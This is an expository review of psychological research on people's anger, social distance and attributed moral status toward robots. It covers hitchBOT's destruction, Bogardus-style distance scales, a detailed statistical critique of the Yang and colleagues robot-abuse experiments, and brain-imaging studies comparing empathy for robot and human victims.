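# Anger and Social Distance Toward Robots, and How They Relate to Attributed Moral Status

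## Anger, social distance and moral status, and how each is measured

Many people get angry when they watch someone kick a robot, and some get angry at a machine that has done harm. People also differ in how closely they are willing to live, work or talk with a robot. Psychologists and researchers in human–robot interaction measure these responses mostly with questionnaires. They want to know how much the responses depend on a robot's humanlike form, the mind people perceive in it, and its *attributed moral status*, which is the moral standing people grant an entity whether or not it has that standing.

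The destruction of a robot called hitchBOT shows why it helps to distinguish anger, social distance and moral status. A small group of Canadian researchers built it in 2014, partly as art and partly as social science. It was about the size of a five-year-old, with pool noodles for limbs and an animated LED face. It could chat but not move, so it depended on strangers for lifts. *How do we feel when a robot dies?* (Fraser, Zeller and colleagues, 2019) reports that it travelled more than 10,000 kilometres across Canada in 26 days without damage. A twin travelled through Germany and the Netherlands, then set out from Massachusetts on 17 July 2015. Two weeks later vandals destroyed it in Philadelphia, and it lay "decapitated and dismembered" on a street in the Old City district, according to CBS News' *Life and times of the hitchhiking robot before brutal demise*.

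Fraser and colleagues analysed 63,632 tweets from before and after the robot's destruction, using a word list that links each word to emotions. The share of anger words was 4.7 times greater afterwards, compared with 3.8 times for disgust and 3.6 for sadness. These figures are rough because the method scores single words, so it misses negation and sarcasm and cannot identify what an emotion is about. People also need words like "destroyed" or "mutilated" to report a robot's destruction, so part of the rise probably reflects the news itself rather than the writers' feelings.

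Still, the tweets contain answers to three separate questions: what people felt, how close they wanted to be to the robot, and what they thought it was owed. People mostly felt dismay, though a minority celebrated. One Twitter user hoped to drive the robot through the capital, and other people had already taken it into their cars. People disagreed about what it was owed. Some wrote of murder and crime, while others regretted the loss of equipment in a successful experiment. One person called hitchBOT "he" and wrote that he had an unpleasant personality and "deserved to die", so this person saw a character in the robot and still thought its destruction was fine. Hickey (2015), in *Don’t you dare blame Philadelphia for hitchBOT’s death*, objected to the outrage itself, after a local tabloid had put the robot on its front page under the headline "CRUEL AND INHUMAN!" while human tragedies were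 also in the news.

### Agents, patients and minds

Moral psychologists divide moral status into two roles. A *moral agent* can do right or wrong, and so can deserve praise or blame. A *moral patient* can be wronged, so others should take its welfare into account. Most people treat a healthy adult as both agent and patient, and a newborn as a patient only. *Perceptions of Moral Patiency Across Social Robot Morphologies* (Banks, 2025) describes moral patients as entities worthy of moral consideration and treats perceived patiency as a status that people ascribe.

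The roles correspond to two dimensions along which people perceive minds, agency and experience, which Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner reported in 2007. A Sentience Institute paper on the *features of moral consideration for artificial intelligences* describes *agency* as the perceived capacity to plan and act, including self-control and memory, and *experience* as the perceived capacity to sense and feel, including pain, fear and joy. People hold entities with agency responsible for what they do, and they grant entities with experience a right to protection from harm. *Sentience* is narrower than experience and means the capacity to have experiences that are good or bad for the one who has them. In studies of robots, all of these terms refer to what people believe about the machine.

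Kurt Gray, Wegner and their co-workers later built two theories on this division. One, *dyadic morality*, holds that people judge acts using a template in which a moral wrong involves an intentional agent and a suffering patient. A video of a man kicking a robot fits this template easily, since the man is plainly the agent and the robot is in the patient's position. The theory also predicts that people who see an obvious wrongdoer will tend to infer a victim who can suffer, an effect called dyadic completion.

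*Moral typecasting* is the claim that the more people see an entity as a moral agent, the less they see it as a moral patient, and vice versa. Saints and villains, for example, both seem to feel less than ordinary people. In an interview for the Sentience Institute's podcast, Kurt Gray discussed why moral exemplars seem insensitive to pain. The theory implies that people who blame a robot for harm should feel less sympathy when somebody hits it.

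Reactions to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched in 2016 and shut down a day later after Twitter users had taught it to produce offensive language, roughly fit this pattern. Fraser and colleagues, summarising an analysis by Gina Neff and Peter Nagy, report that in most reactions people saw Tay either as a helpless victim of human behaviour or as a threat. This illustrates the pattern but doesn't test it, since the two groups may simply have disagreed about the technology.

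Ratings of current systems also separate the roles. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), participants rated 14 AI systems, along with 12 other entities for comparison. Of the AI systems, a self-driving Tesla rated highest on moral agency, and Jennie, a robotic pet dog, rated highest on moral patiency. A Roomba vacuum cleaner came last on both. This is consistent with typecasting, which describes a trade-off that appears once people have cast an entity in one role. Across entities in general, something with no apparent mind gets little of either, and in the 2007 work agency and experience both correlated positively with attributed patiency.

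### Anger and its neighbours

Psychologists usually treat anger as a response to a violated norm, in which the angry person blames whoever violated it. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, chose anger for this reason when they studied reactions to robot abuse, meaning treatment that would count as aggression if its target were a person or an animal. When the norm is a moral one, researchers often call this anger *moral outrage*, and many measure it together with the wish to see the wrongdoer punished.

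A mistreated robot can also arouse empathy, guilt and eeriness, which are directed at different things than anger is. Empathy is a response to the victim's state, real or imagined, so it makes little sense without some idea that the victim feels something. Anger doesn't require that idea, since a person can be furious at a vandal who smashes a bus shelter. Guilt is directed at oneself, so it mostly arises when the participant does the damage. Fraser and colleagues mention an experiment in which people who had to destroy a robot with a hammer described guilt and uneasiness, though apparently all of them complied. Eeriness is unease at how a robot looks or moves, and it requires no wrongdoing.

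Yang and colleagues measured anger with a four-item self-report scale. Participants watched a video of people mistreating a robot and reported how *irritated*, *angry*, *annoyed* and *aggravated* they had felt while watching. The items come from James Dillard and Eugenia Peck's (2001) work on emotion and persuasion. Using four near-synonyms is more reliable than using one word, because quirks in how a participant interprets each word partly cancel out.

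The four words also don't specify a target, so a high score could mean anger at the person who kicks, annoyance at the waste of an expensive machine, or irritation at having to watch the clip. "Annoyed" and "irritated" are mild enough to cover all of these. The setting makes anger at the abuser the most natural reading, but researchers need more than the score to confirm it, such as open-ended answers. This ambiguity matters more in studies of machines that do harm, where the robot, its owner and its manufacturer are all plausible targets.

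### Social distance, from Bogardus to robots

Social distance began as an idea about human groups. *Renaming Schizophrenia and Stigma Reduction* traces the concept to Robert Park and Ernest Burgess in the 1920s. In the same decade, the American sociologist Emory Bogardus turned it into a questionnaire to measure attitudes towards racial and ethnic groups. He asked respondents which relationships, from remote to intimate, they would accept with members of each group. Researchers still use versions of his questionnaire to study prejudice and the stigma of mental illness.

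The scale is cumulative, or a *Guttman scale*, so agreement with an intimate relationship should imply agreement with every more distant one. *Effects of Renaming Schizophrenia on Destigmatization among Medical Students* describes a version with seven statements, ranging from willingness to stay in the same city as a patient to willingness to marry one. Respondents agree or disagree with each statement, and the total runs from 0 to 7, with higher scores indicating more distance.

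Suppose a scale for robots has seven statements, ordered from remote to close: the respondent would accept the robot in their city, in their workplace, standing next to them, in their home, as a partner in conversation, as a friend, and as someone to trust with a secret. Anna accepts the first four and refuses the last three, so her distance score is 3. If the scale is truly cumulative, a researcher can reconstruct all of her answers from that score. Ben also scores 3, but he refuses to have the robot at home and is happy to talk to it, so the researcher can't tell from his score which three relationships he refused.

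Seven yes-or-no answers can form 128 patterns, and only eight of them fit the ladder. Researchers therefore check how often real answers break the order. One common index, the coefficient of reproducibility, is

1 − (answers out of place ÷ all answers)

With 100 respondents and seven statements, there are 700 answers. If 42 are out of place, the coefficient is 0.94, which is above the usual threshold of 0.90. Researchers call this kind of check scalogram analysis.

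Ben's pattern is not strange for robots. Between people, conversation and physical closeness tend to increase together. But somebody may confide in a robot and not want it moving around the kitchen, or work beside a warehouse robot all day without ever speaking to it. A single ladder of social distance therefore seems a poor fit for attitudes toward robots.

The scale now in use for robots has three dimensions. Banks and Edwards (2019), in *A Common Social Distance Scale for Robots and Humans*, define social distance as "the degree of felt understanding of and intimacy with an individual or group". They complained that earlier studies had measured surrogates, such as how much people disclosed to a robot or how near they stood to it. Their own scale took four stages:

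1. They generated a pool of candidate items systematically.
2. Laypeople rated the candidates while thinking about social distance.
3. A scalogram analysis and first validity tests thinned out the items.
4. A final round tested whether the remaining items were cumulative and whether scores predicted what they should.

The resulting scale has 15 items, or 18 with the "none" options, which presumably let respondents refuse every degree of closeness. The items cover physical distance, such as standing next to the robot, relational distance, such as accepting it as a buddy, and conversational distance, such as sharing a deep secret with it. Yang and colleagues, who adapted the scale and give these examples, found that participants were much more willing to accept physical closeness (a mean of 5.72) than relational (3.24) or conversational closeness (3.19), a difference that a single total score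 would have hidden.

### Which way the numbers run

A high score on a "social distance" scale can mean either more distance or less, so anyone comparing these studies has to check the direction of scoring first. It means more distance in the schizophrenia studies and in *The Impact of Linguistic Form of Labels on Desire for Social Distance*, although that paper calculates the score differently. Its respondents rated whether they would, for example, have lunch with a person or trust the person with their child, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 5 meant "I certainly would not", and the score is the average of their ratings.

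Robot studies often score social distance in reverse, so that a higher score means less distance. Halpern and Katz (2013), in *Close But Not Stuck*, adapted seven Bogardus statements to robots and asked students to rate their agreement from 1 to 8. The statements said it was fine for robots to teach in schools, work in the neighbourhood or live in people's houses, so a student with a high score on this "Robotic Social Distance" scale wanted less distance. Yang and colleagues' "relational distance" also measures willingness to have a relationship with a robot. Their spider-like robot scored 0.508 points below a two-legged one, which means participants were less willing to have a relationship with the spider-like robot.

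Two other quantities have similar names. One is physical spacing, which researchers measure in metres, for instance by having a robot approach until the participant stops it. The physical items of the Banks and Edwards scale instead measure stated willingness to be near the robot, and a person may be willing to stand next to a robot but still prefer that it pass at arm's length. The other is difference in rank. Kim and Mutlu (2014), in *How social distance shapes human–robot interaction*, used "social distance" to cover physical proximity, rank, and whether human and robot cooperated or competed. In their first experiment, 32 people played a card-matching game with a humanlike robot that acted as supervisor or subordinate and stayed close or far away. People had a better experience with the supervisor when it was close and with the subordinate when it was distant. The exact pattern is uncertain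 with so small a sample, but proximity and rank are different variables, and neither measures a wish for friendship.

### Measuring moral status itself

Anger at robot abuse may sometimes reflect a belief that the robot has moral status, but people can also be angry because they think the abuser has wronged only the owner, or that kicking anything lifelike reveals a nasty character. A person's feelings can also differ from their moral judgement. After watching someone tear the legs off the spider-like robot, a participant in the study by Yang and colleagues called the treatment morally acceptable and, in the same sentence, admitted to feeling hurt by the sight.

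Social distance is no better than anger as a substitute for measuring moral status. The Roomba ranked last among the AI systems on both moral agency and moral patiency, yet millions of people live with one. People can also want nothing to do with a group and still believe that its members have full rights. Even affection for a robot doesn't necessarily mean granting it moral standing. Fraser and colleagues describe an analysis by Batya Friedman and colleagues of 3,119 forum posts about AIBO, Sony's robot dog. Most users wrote of it as having lifelike qualities, mental states and a social rapport with them, but only 12% expressed the view that it had moral standing.

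The measures may well correlate. In three studies of a "moral mind heuristic", Banks found that judgements of a humanoid robot's mind, morality and trustworthiness tend to arise together on first exposure, although the construct became unstable when participants met the robot in person. Such a correlation is a finding about people, and researchers can establish it only by measuring each variable separately.

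The HRI Scale Database, an online catalogue of questionnaires for human–robot interaction, lists four under morality. Each has a rating out of 100, based on how many guidelines for sound scale development it met.

| Scale | Developers | Items | Dimensions | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived Moral Patiency | Banks and others, 2023 | 18 | care, fairness, authority, loyalty, purity, liberty | 92 |
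| Perceived Moral Agency | Banks, 2019 | 10 | morality, dependency | 85 |
| Robot Rights and Responsibilities | Mays and others, 2024 | 30 | rights, responsibilities, capabilities | 85 |
| Moral Concern for Robots | Nomura and others, 2019 | 21 | basic moral concern, concern for psychological harm | 38 |

The patiency and moral concern scales suit studies of what a robot is owed, and the agency scale suits studies of blame. The rights and responsibilities scale covers both moral patiency and moral agency, so researchers need to report its dimensions separately. The database lists scales of perceived mind and eeriness under other headings, and a high score on either does not mean that a respondent attributes moral status to the robot.

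Older studies often mixed perceived mind and moral status in a single scale. Halpern and Katz measured "human-likeness" with eight items, including statements that robots have emotions, that robots should have rights like pets or people, and that mistreating a robot is wrong. The first is about perceived mind, the other two are about moral status, and none of the three is about how human a robot looks. The "human-likeness" score explained a further 8.8% of the variation in students' willingness to accept robots, but because it combines such items, it is unclear whether perceived mind or attributed moral status accounted for this.

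## Watching people break and kick robots

Yang and colleagues measured anger and social distance in the same people, just after they had watched somebody mistreat a robot. They published the results as two preprints. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported viewers' emotions, their facial expressions and how eerie they found the robot. The January 2026 preprint added social distance and moral values.

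Both preprints appear to describe the same group of people. Each has 201 participants, including 107 men and 93 women, with a mean age of 43.60 and a mean anger score of 3.77. But in their January preprint, Yang and colleagues cited the October one as previous research that agrees with their findings. If the sample is the same, that agreement isn't a replication, because both preprints describe a single experiment.

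### Three clips

Yang and colleagues recruited the participants through Prolific, an online research platform, and randomly assigned each of them to one of three clips. Each clip lasted about 35 seconds and came from an existing public video. In one, a person tears the legs one at a time off "Spider", a many-legged mechanical robot. In another, people kick and push "Twofoot", a two-legged walking robot that keeps falling over. In the third, people hit, shove and taunt a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. Software recorded the viewers' faces through their webcams during the clip, and afterwards the viewers filled in questionnaires and answered six open questions.

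| Average per viewer | Spider | Twofoot | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived humanness | 2.01 | 2.52 | 2.76 |
| Self-reported anger | 3.04 | 4.19 | 4.12 |
| Self-reported guilt | 2.70 | 3.46 | 3.15 |
| Brief anger expressions | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.06 |

The humanness ratings were a check on whether the robots differed in how human they seemed. The Spider scored significantly lower than the other two, but the gap between Twofoot and the humanoid could easily be chance (p = 0.20). So the experiment compares one less humanlike robot with two that seemed about equally humanlike. None of them seemed very human, since a score of 2.76 is below the midpoint of a five-point scale and well below that of a seven-point one.

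Viewers of Twofoot and the humanoid reported clearly more anger than viewers of the Spider, by 1.15 and 1.08 points respectively. The anger scores had an overall standard deviation (the typical spread of scores) of 1.91, so each gap is about 0.6 standard deviations. Researchers often express gaps this way to compare them across studies that use different scales.

That is a moderate effect. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen Twofoot viewer would be angrier than a randomly chosen Spider viewer about two times in three. Robot type accounted for about 8% of the variation in anger, so most of the differences between viewers had other sources.

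### The robot or the clip?

Yang and colleagues conclude that anthropomorphism, by which they mostly mean the robot's humanlike form, mainly drives people's protective responses. Similarly, Laurel Riek and her co-workers found in 2009 that people reported more empathy for abused robots when the robots were more humanlike, as Tolj, Neef and Bruno (2026) recount in *Sympathy as a Lens for Human–Robot Interaction*. But the three clips differ in many ways besides the robot's shape.

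The Spider lost its legs, while people kicked and shoved the other robots. The comparison would understate the effect of humanlike form if viewers thought dismemberment was worse, but many apparently didn't. Some Spider viewers took the scene for an engineering test and wondered how many legs the robot could lose and still walk. In the other two clips, according to Yang and colleagues, people laugh at the robot as they kick and push it, which is a much plainer sign of malice than removing the Spider's legs one by one. Viewers could have been angrier at those people whatever the robot looked like.

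The study also used only one clip for each robot. With 201 viewers, it gives a reasonable estimate of how angry these three clips make people, but a poor estimate of how people respond to humanlike robots in general. Thousands more viewers wouldn't improve the second estimate, because each robot would still appear in only one setting, with one set of attackers and one style of abuse. Researchers would need several clips per robot, ideally with the same actions done to every robot.

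The study also had no control group that saw the robots unharmed, so we can't tell how much of anyone's anger the abuse caused. The Spider viewers' average of 3.04 suggests that they weren't wholly indifferent, but some of that could be irritation at the clip or the mood people are in when they fill in online surveys.

In YouTube comments, by contrast, a robot's form had little to do with how people reacted to its abuse. Tolj and colleagues collected 103,413 comments on videos of people abusing humanoid robots, animal-like robots and cart-shaped delivery robots. They ran six language-analysis programs that label a comment as positive, neutral or negative. In the 27,427 comments on which all six agreed, negative was clearly the most common label for every type of robot. Cramér's V, which measures the association between robot type and sentiment on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.032 for those comments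 and no higher than 0.085 in the two larger sets they tested. Even the carts, which have little that is human about them beyond LED eyes and names, drew plenty of pity. The phrase "poor Austin", about one of the delivery robots, appeared 224 times.

A negative comment isn't necessarily angry. For the three large language models among the six programs, Tolj and colleagues defined the negative label to include pity, moral condemnation and jokes about robots taking revenge. Their data also confound the robot's form with the context, in the opposite direction from the experiment, because the humanoids were mostly being tested while the carts were mostly being bullied. About 80% of the comments on humanoids come from a single film by the manufacturer Boston Dynamics, in which someone pushes its Atlas robot with a hockey stick as part of a demonstration. All of the comments on carts come from one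 channel devoted to videos of robot abuse.

If bullying makes people angrier than testing does, that difference would hide an effect of humanlike form on YouTube and exaggerate one in the experiment. Tolj and colleagues suggest that viewers may judge the two contexts differently. But they also found that commenters on the demonstration films focused on the brief moments of abuse, which suggests that a testing context doesn't fully excuse it. Neither study can separate the effect of form from that of context, so the experiment by Yang and colleagues is weaker evidence for an effect of form than its random assignment suggests.

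### Willingness to be close

Social distance differed between the robots in the same direction as anger, but the differences were smaller. Yang and colleagues scored distance as willingness to be close, so a positive gap in the table below means that viewers wanted to be *closer* to that robot than to the Spider. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Gap from the Spider | Twofoot | Humanoid |
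|---|---|---|
| Anger | 1.14 (0.52 to 1.77) | 1.09 (0.47 to 1.72) |
| Relational closeness | 0.51 (0.03 to 0.99) | 0.59 (0.11 to 1.07) |
| Conversational closeness | 0.45 (−0.11 to 1.02) | 0.70 (0.14 to 1.27) |

The gaps in closeness range from about 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, compared with 0.6 for anger. According to the text of the January preprint, viewers were more willing to talk to both robots than to the Spider. The table doesn't support this for Twofoot, because the interval includes zero.

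The relational gap for Twofoot is also less certain than it looks. Yang and colleagues say they corrected their comparisons with Holm's method, which reduces false positives from running several tests. With three comparisons, it multiplies the smallest p-value by three and the next smallest by two. But the published intervals match uncorrected ones. Dividing the Twofoot gap by its standard error (0.508 ÷ 0.242) gives 2.10, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04. Holm's correction would raise that to about 0.07. The gap would remain significant under less strict procedures for three groups, so the result is borderline. Both of the humanoid's gaps stay just under the usual 0.05 threshold after correction.

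Yang and colleagues report no effect of robot type on physical closeness. Average willingness to be near the robot was already high, so there may have been little room for a more humanlike body to raise it.

The differences in closeness may have nothing to do with abuse. People might rather talk to a two-legged robot than to a mechanical spider even when they haven't seen either one abused, and a control group would have shown whether they do.

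Anger and willingness to be close were both higher for the other two robots than for the Spider. But neither preprint reports a correlation between the two across individual participants, so it's unknown whether the people who got angriest were also the most willing to befriend the robot.

The group averages can't show whether anger and willingness to be the robot's friend are related among individual viewers. Suppose the kicking in the Twofoot clip adds one point to every viewer's anger, and the robot's looks add half a point to every viewer's willingness to be its friend. Both averages would rise even if anger and willingness were unrelated among those viewers, or negatively related, for instance if the most upset viewers also wanted least to do with robots. Yang and colleagues have both scores for each participant, so they could check this in a few minutes.

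### Guilt and eeriness

Yang and colleagues write in the abstract of the October preprint that guilt was significantly higher for both Twofoot and the humanoid than for the Spider. Their table supports this for Twofoot, with a gap of 0.76. The gap for the humanoid is 0.45, but the interval runs from −0.13 to 1.04, so the true gap may well be zero.

The meaning of the guilt scores is also unclear. Yang and colleagues read them as discomfort at having watched abuse passively. Participants rated how guilty and how ashamed they felt, and one viewer of the humanoid clip wrote of being ashamed to belong to the human race. That is shame at what other people did, which is closer to anger at the abusers than to guilt about one's own behavior.

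The boldest claims in the October preprint are about eeriness. Yang and colleagues tested for an "uncanny valley", in which robots that look almost but not quite human cause unease. They measured eeriness and a "spine-tingling" quality, and they report a clear valley, with Twofoot, the robot of intermediate humanness, significantly more uncanny than the other two.

The spine-tingling scores fit that description. Twofoot scored 0.92 points above the Spider and 0.67 above the humanoid, and both gaps are significant. For eeriness, Twofoot scored 0.69 above the Spider, but its lead of 0.39 over the humanoid has an interval from −0.07 to 0.85, which includes zero. Eeriness therefore rose from the Spider to Twofoot but did not reliably fall from Twofoot to the humanoid.

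Evidence for an uncanny valley also requires knowing which robots seem more human, and viewers didn't reliably rate the humanoid as more human than Twofoot. The difference between the two robots' spine-tingling ratings could come from how they moved or from the clips. Viewers rated each robot after watching people attack it, so some of their unease may have been about the attack.

Yang and colleagues conclude that uncanniness heightens people's protective impulses. Self-reported anger does not support this, because Twofoot and the humanoid made people equally angry despite the difference in spine-tingling. The weaker claim that an eerie robot can still make people angry on its behalf is better supported. The stronger claim depends on the facial recordings.

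### Anger on the face

The facial-coding program, Affdex, detects movements such as a lowered brow and estimates which emotion they express. Yang and colleagues counted the anger expressions that lasted less than a second. People who watched Twofoot averaged 0.42 of these, compared with 0.06 for the humanoid and 0.01 for the Spider, and Twofoot's difference from each is statistically significant. Yang and colleagues suggest that people's usual scripts for abuse don't fit a robot between machine and human, so viewers have to think harder and the effort shows on their faces.

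The counts are too low to support that explanation. Multiplying the averages by the number of viewers gives about 32 expressions from 201 people. About 27 came from Twofoot viewers, four from humanoid viewers and one from a Spider viewer.

Those 27 expressions also came from a small share of the viewers. If they had been scattered at random, their standard deviation would have been about 0.4. It was 0.891, which is only possible if at least one viewer produced several. In the arrangement that involves the most people, one viewer shows about a dozen expressions and some twenty others show one each, so at least nine in ten viewers showed none. That one viewer would have to be in the Twofoot group, since the other groups produced only about five expressions between them. Dropping that person would cut the Twofoot average from 0.42 to about 0.23. Yang and colleagues used an analysis of variance,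 which assumes a similar spread of scores in each group and is poorly suited to data like these.

Affdex is also not very sensitive to anger. In *A Comparison of the Affectiva iMotions Facial Expression Analysis Software With EMG* (Kulke, Feyerabend and Schacht, 2020), 20 students copied happy, angry and neutral faces. The program could tell the posed angry faces from the neutral ones, but on its scale from 0 to 100, the angry faces averaged only 8.88 for anger, while the happy faces averaged 67.53 for joy.

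Spontaneous anger is harder to detect than posed anger. Westermann, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring facial mimicry*, showed 33 people short videos of faces turning angry and measured their responses with the Affdex software and with electrodes over the frowning muscle. The electrodes detected a response after about 0.4 seconds, but Affdex detected none. The participants were watching angry faces rather than a kicked robot, but their slight frowns are probably a fair guide to what a webcam has to detect in someone watching a video at home.

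This explains how people who watched the humanoid could report as much anger as those who watched Twofoot, yet show almost none of it on their faces. The program probably missed most of the anger in both groups, and the difference between them may be due to a few expressive people. Some of the expressions it counted as anger may have been concentration, which also makes people frown.

The number of usable recordings is also odd, because the published statistics imply that all 201 viewers supplied facial data. Westermann and colleagues dropped five of 38 participants from their laboratory study because of problems such as poor lighting and glasses. Webcam recordings made at home probably fail at least as often, so it matters whether failed recordings were counted as zero anger.

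### Moral values

In the January preprint, Yang and colleagues asked whether people's general moral outlook changes how they respond. They used a 20-item questionnaire based on moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Care and fairness are the "individualizing" foundations, and the other three are the "binding" ones. Each participant's "progressivism" score was their average on the individualizing foundations minus their average on the binding ones. Yang and colleagues split the sample at the median score of 1.63, into 100 people with high progressivism and 101 with low.

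The high group was more willing to be physically close to the robot (mean 5.97 versus 5.46, a difference of a little under 0.4 standard deviations). Yang and colleagues report no such difference for anger, relational closeness or conversational closeness. They also found no significant interaction between moral outlook and robot type, and so no evidence that humanlike form matters more to one group than to the other.

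Robot type affected anger and the wish for friendship or conversation, while moral outlook affected only the willingness to be nearby. This is another reason to treat the dimensions of social distance separately. I would be cautious about the moral outlook result, because the theory does not obviously predict that valuing fairness over loyalty would make people more willing to be near a robot.

The median split makes the result harder to trust. It puts people who scored 1.60 and 1.66 in opposite groups, but treats a score of 1.60 the same as a score of zero. When scores are normally distributed and the relationship is linear, a median split explains only about 64% of the variance that the original scores would explain. The split also weakens the test for an interaction, which was already weak because only 33 low scorers and 37 high scorers saw the Spider.

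Yang and colleagues conclude that people's moral concern for a robot depends on how humanlike it is, and that people's moral outlook affects only how they argue about it. The second conclusion relies on what participants wrote, since the scores don't show it.

### What viewers wrote

Participants answered open questions about what went through their minds, whether the treatment was morally acceptable, how they would have reacted if the victim had been an animal, whether society should protect robots, and who should be responsible for protecting them. Yang and colleagues sorted the answers into themes, separately for high and low progressivism.

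People who watched the spider video mostly treated the robot as just a machine. They wrote that it wasn't alive and couldn't feel, so morality didn't apply, and that its owner's property rights protected it enough. Low scorers tended to state this flatly, while high scorers more often explained it and sometimes admitted they felt bad anyway.

Viewers of the other two robots wrote about bullying. Many criticised the abusers' character, and one asked, "If you bully a machine, would you bully a child?" Among the low scorers, roughly 40% supported some form of legal protection and 60% opposed it. High scorers wrote more angrily, and several said protection should depend on what robots might become. One wrote, "If they become sentient then yes, there should be laws," and was evidently not claiming that the robot in the clip was sentient.

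These answers help show whom people were angry at, which the anger scale does not. Viewers who named a target mostly named the people in the clip. The answers are less useful for comparing the robots, because Yang and colleagues sorted what seem to be the same answers differently in their two preprints. In January, they described Spider viewers as agreed in rejecting special protection. In October, they had reported a strong counter-argument among Spider viewers, some of whom wanted rules because cruelty to machines might spread to living beings. They had also described self-conscious, "irrational" empathy as unique to the Spider. But the January preprint quotes a viewer of one of the more humanlike robots who wrote, "I did feel bad, but that robot has no feelings."

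The October preprint also contradicts itself about the third robot. Yang and colleagues call the Unitree "fully humanoid" in the methods but "animal-like" and "four-legged" in the results. The January preprint identifies it as the G1, a humanoid, and the viewers' words fit that. One compared it to a toaster that "now resembles a human being".

The mistake matters because Yang and colleagues use the robot's supposed animal form to explain why viewers compared the abuse to animal cruelty and discussed something like animal rights. A simpler explanation is that one of the questions asked viewers to imagine an animal in the robot's place. The wording of a question could also explain the theme of "shared responsibility" for Twofoot. The question about responsibility gave individuals, companies and government as examples, and one participant called for "a combination of the aforementioned stakeholders".

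### Moral status and perceived mind

Apart from these written answers, the experiment has no measure of attributed moral status. It therefore gives little support to the claim that humanlike form determines whether people extend moral consideration to robots, and other evidence goes against that claim. Banks analysed 1,395 stories in which 465 people described how humans might treat a robot morally or immorally, and looked for 36 forms of perceived moral patiency. These forms were present to largely the same degree whether the robot was humanlike, animal-like or mechanical. Writing a story about a robot is very different from watching one fall over, so form might still affect how angry people get in the moment without changing what they think a robot is owed.

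Yang and colleagues didn't measure perceived mind either, and their humanness ratings aren't a substitute for it. In *I saw it on YouTube*, Küster, Swiderska and Gunkel showed 160 people popular videos of Boston Dynamics robots and a robot vacuum cleaner. According to Tolj and colleagues' summary, viewers credited an animal-like robot that opened a door with more agency, experience and consciousness than a humanoid, but thought the humanoid more deserving of compassion. The Twofoot and humanoid clips could therefore have angered people even if they saw no more mind in those robots than in the Spider.

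## Robot victims compared with human victims, and whether bystanders act

Yang and colleagues showed people only robots, so we can't tell from the anger scores whether viewers would have been angrier to see someone kick a person, or less angry if the target were a vending machine. Other researchers have made such comparisons, though they mostly measured empathy and distress rather than anger. A few have also staged abuse in front of people to see whether anyone would step in.

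### The toy dinosaur

The best-known comparison involves Pleo, a toy robot shaped like a baby dinosaur. In *An Experimental Study on Emotional Reactions Towards a Robot*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues (2013) showed each participant a video of friendly treatment and a video of what the researchers called torture. Gizmodo reported 40 participants. Some had played with a Pleo for ten minutes beforehand, and the others had never seen one.

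The torture video raised viewers' skin conductance, a measure of arousal that increases with sweating. Viewers also reported more negative feelings, fewer positive ones, and concern for the robot. Skin conductance alone can't show which emotion they felt, since it rises with anger, fear, surprise and excitement. Because this first experiment compared torture only with affection, it's unclear how much of the response was specific to a robot and how much would also occur if viewers watched someone throttle a teddy bear.

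The ten minutes of play made no detectable difference. This is only weak evidence that familiarity doesn't matter, because with about 20 people per group the experiment would often have missed a difference smaller than 0.9 standard deviations. Another team later found the main result again when it showed 62 people either a friendly or a torture video of Pleo. Those who saw the torture video felt worse, and their faces showed more of the movements associated with unpleasantness.

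Rosenthal-von der Pütten and her colleagues then compared Pleo with a human victim. They scanned 14 volunteers with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Brain scans show humans feel for robots*, the clips showed affection toward a woman in a green T-shirt, the green dinosaur and a green box. A press account, *Humans feel empathy for robots study shows*, adds that the violent clip of the woman involved a plastic bag and a noose.

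The scans showed no difference between responses to the woman and the robot when they were treated affectionately, but they did when the treatment was violent. Suzuki, Galli and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring empathy for human and robot hand pain using electroencephalography*, summarise the result as higher activity in the right limbic system, a set of regions involved in emotion, when the victim was human. The volunteers also reported more distress for the woman.

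Press coverage emphasised the similarity between viewers' responses to the robot and to the person, but that similarity was for hugs and tickles, and failing to find a difference among 14 people doesn't show that there is none. Viewers responded more strongly to abuse of the person than to abuse of the robot. The clips could still understate how much more people care about a human victim, because viewers presumably knew that nobody was really strangling the woman, while the robot may have been taking real damage.

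A brain scan gets around people's reluctance to report feelings for a robot, as Gizmodo suggested, but only partly. The same brain regions are active in many emotional states, so researchers still need to ask people what they felt to interpret the scan.

### More humanlike victims

The gap might be narrower for a robot that looks more human than a dinosaur does. Riek, Rabinowitch and colleagues (2009), in *Empathizing with robots*, tested part of this idea in an online experiment in which 120 participants saw people mistreat four robots that ranged from mechanical to human-looking. Participants empathised more with the more human-looking robots. Their general level of empathy didn't predict how much empathy they expressed for the robots.

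Four robots are a small sample of the range of robot appearances, and the result is 17 years old. It agrees with Yang and colleagues, who found more anger for their two more humanlike robots, but not with Tolj and colleagues' analysis of YouTube comments, in which the robot's form hardly mattered.

Suzuki and colleagues matched the victims' shapes more closely by showing 15 students photographs of human and robot hands with the same basic shape. Some photographs showed a hand being hurt, for example by a knife cutting a finger. In the matching harmless photographs, the knife lay a short distance away. The researchers recorded the students' brain activity through electrodes on the scalp, using electroencephalography (EEG). They averaged the recordings from more than 100 viewings of each type of picture so that the response to the picture stood out from unrelated activity.

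The researchers were mainly interested in the P3, a positive wave measured from about a third of a second after the picture appeared. In the later half of the wave, from 500 to 650 milliseconds, painful pictures produced a stronger response than harmless ones. This effect was large, about 1.4 times its typical spread between participants, and didn't differ significantly between human and robot hands (p = 0.18). In the earlier half, the difference between painful and harmless pictures was significant for human hands (p = 0.018) but not for robot hands (p = 0.38).

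The earlier result does not establish that empathy for robots starts more slowly. The effect was significant for human hands and not for robot hands, but the direct test of the difference between the two effects gave p = 0.079, and Suzuki and colleagues say their conclusion needs caution for that reason. They are less cautious about the later half, where they call the effects for humans and robots "identical". With 15 people, the experiment had a good chance of detecting only a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed a moderate one.

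The clearest difference came at 300 to 350 milliseconds, when the response was larger for injured robot hands than for injured human hands. Suzuki and colleagues think this may reflect how unnatural it looks when a knife cuts a robot.

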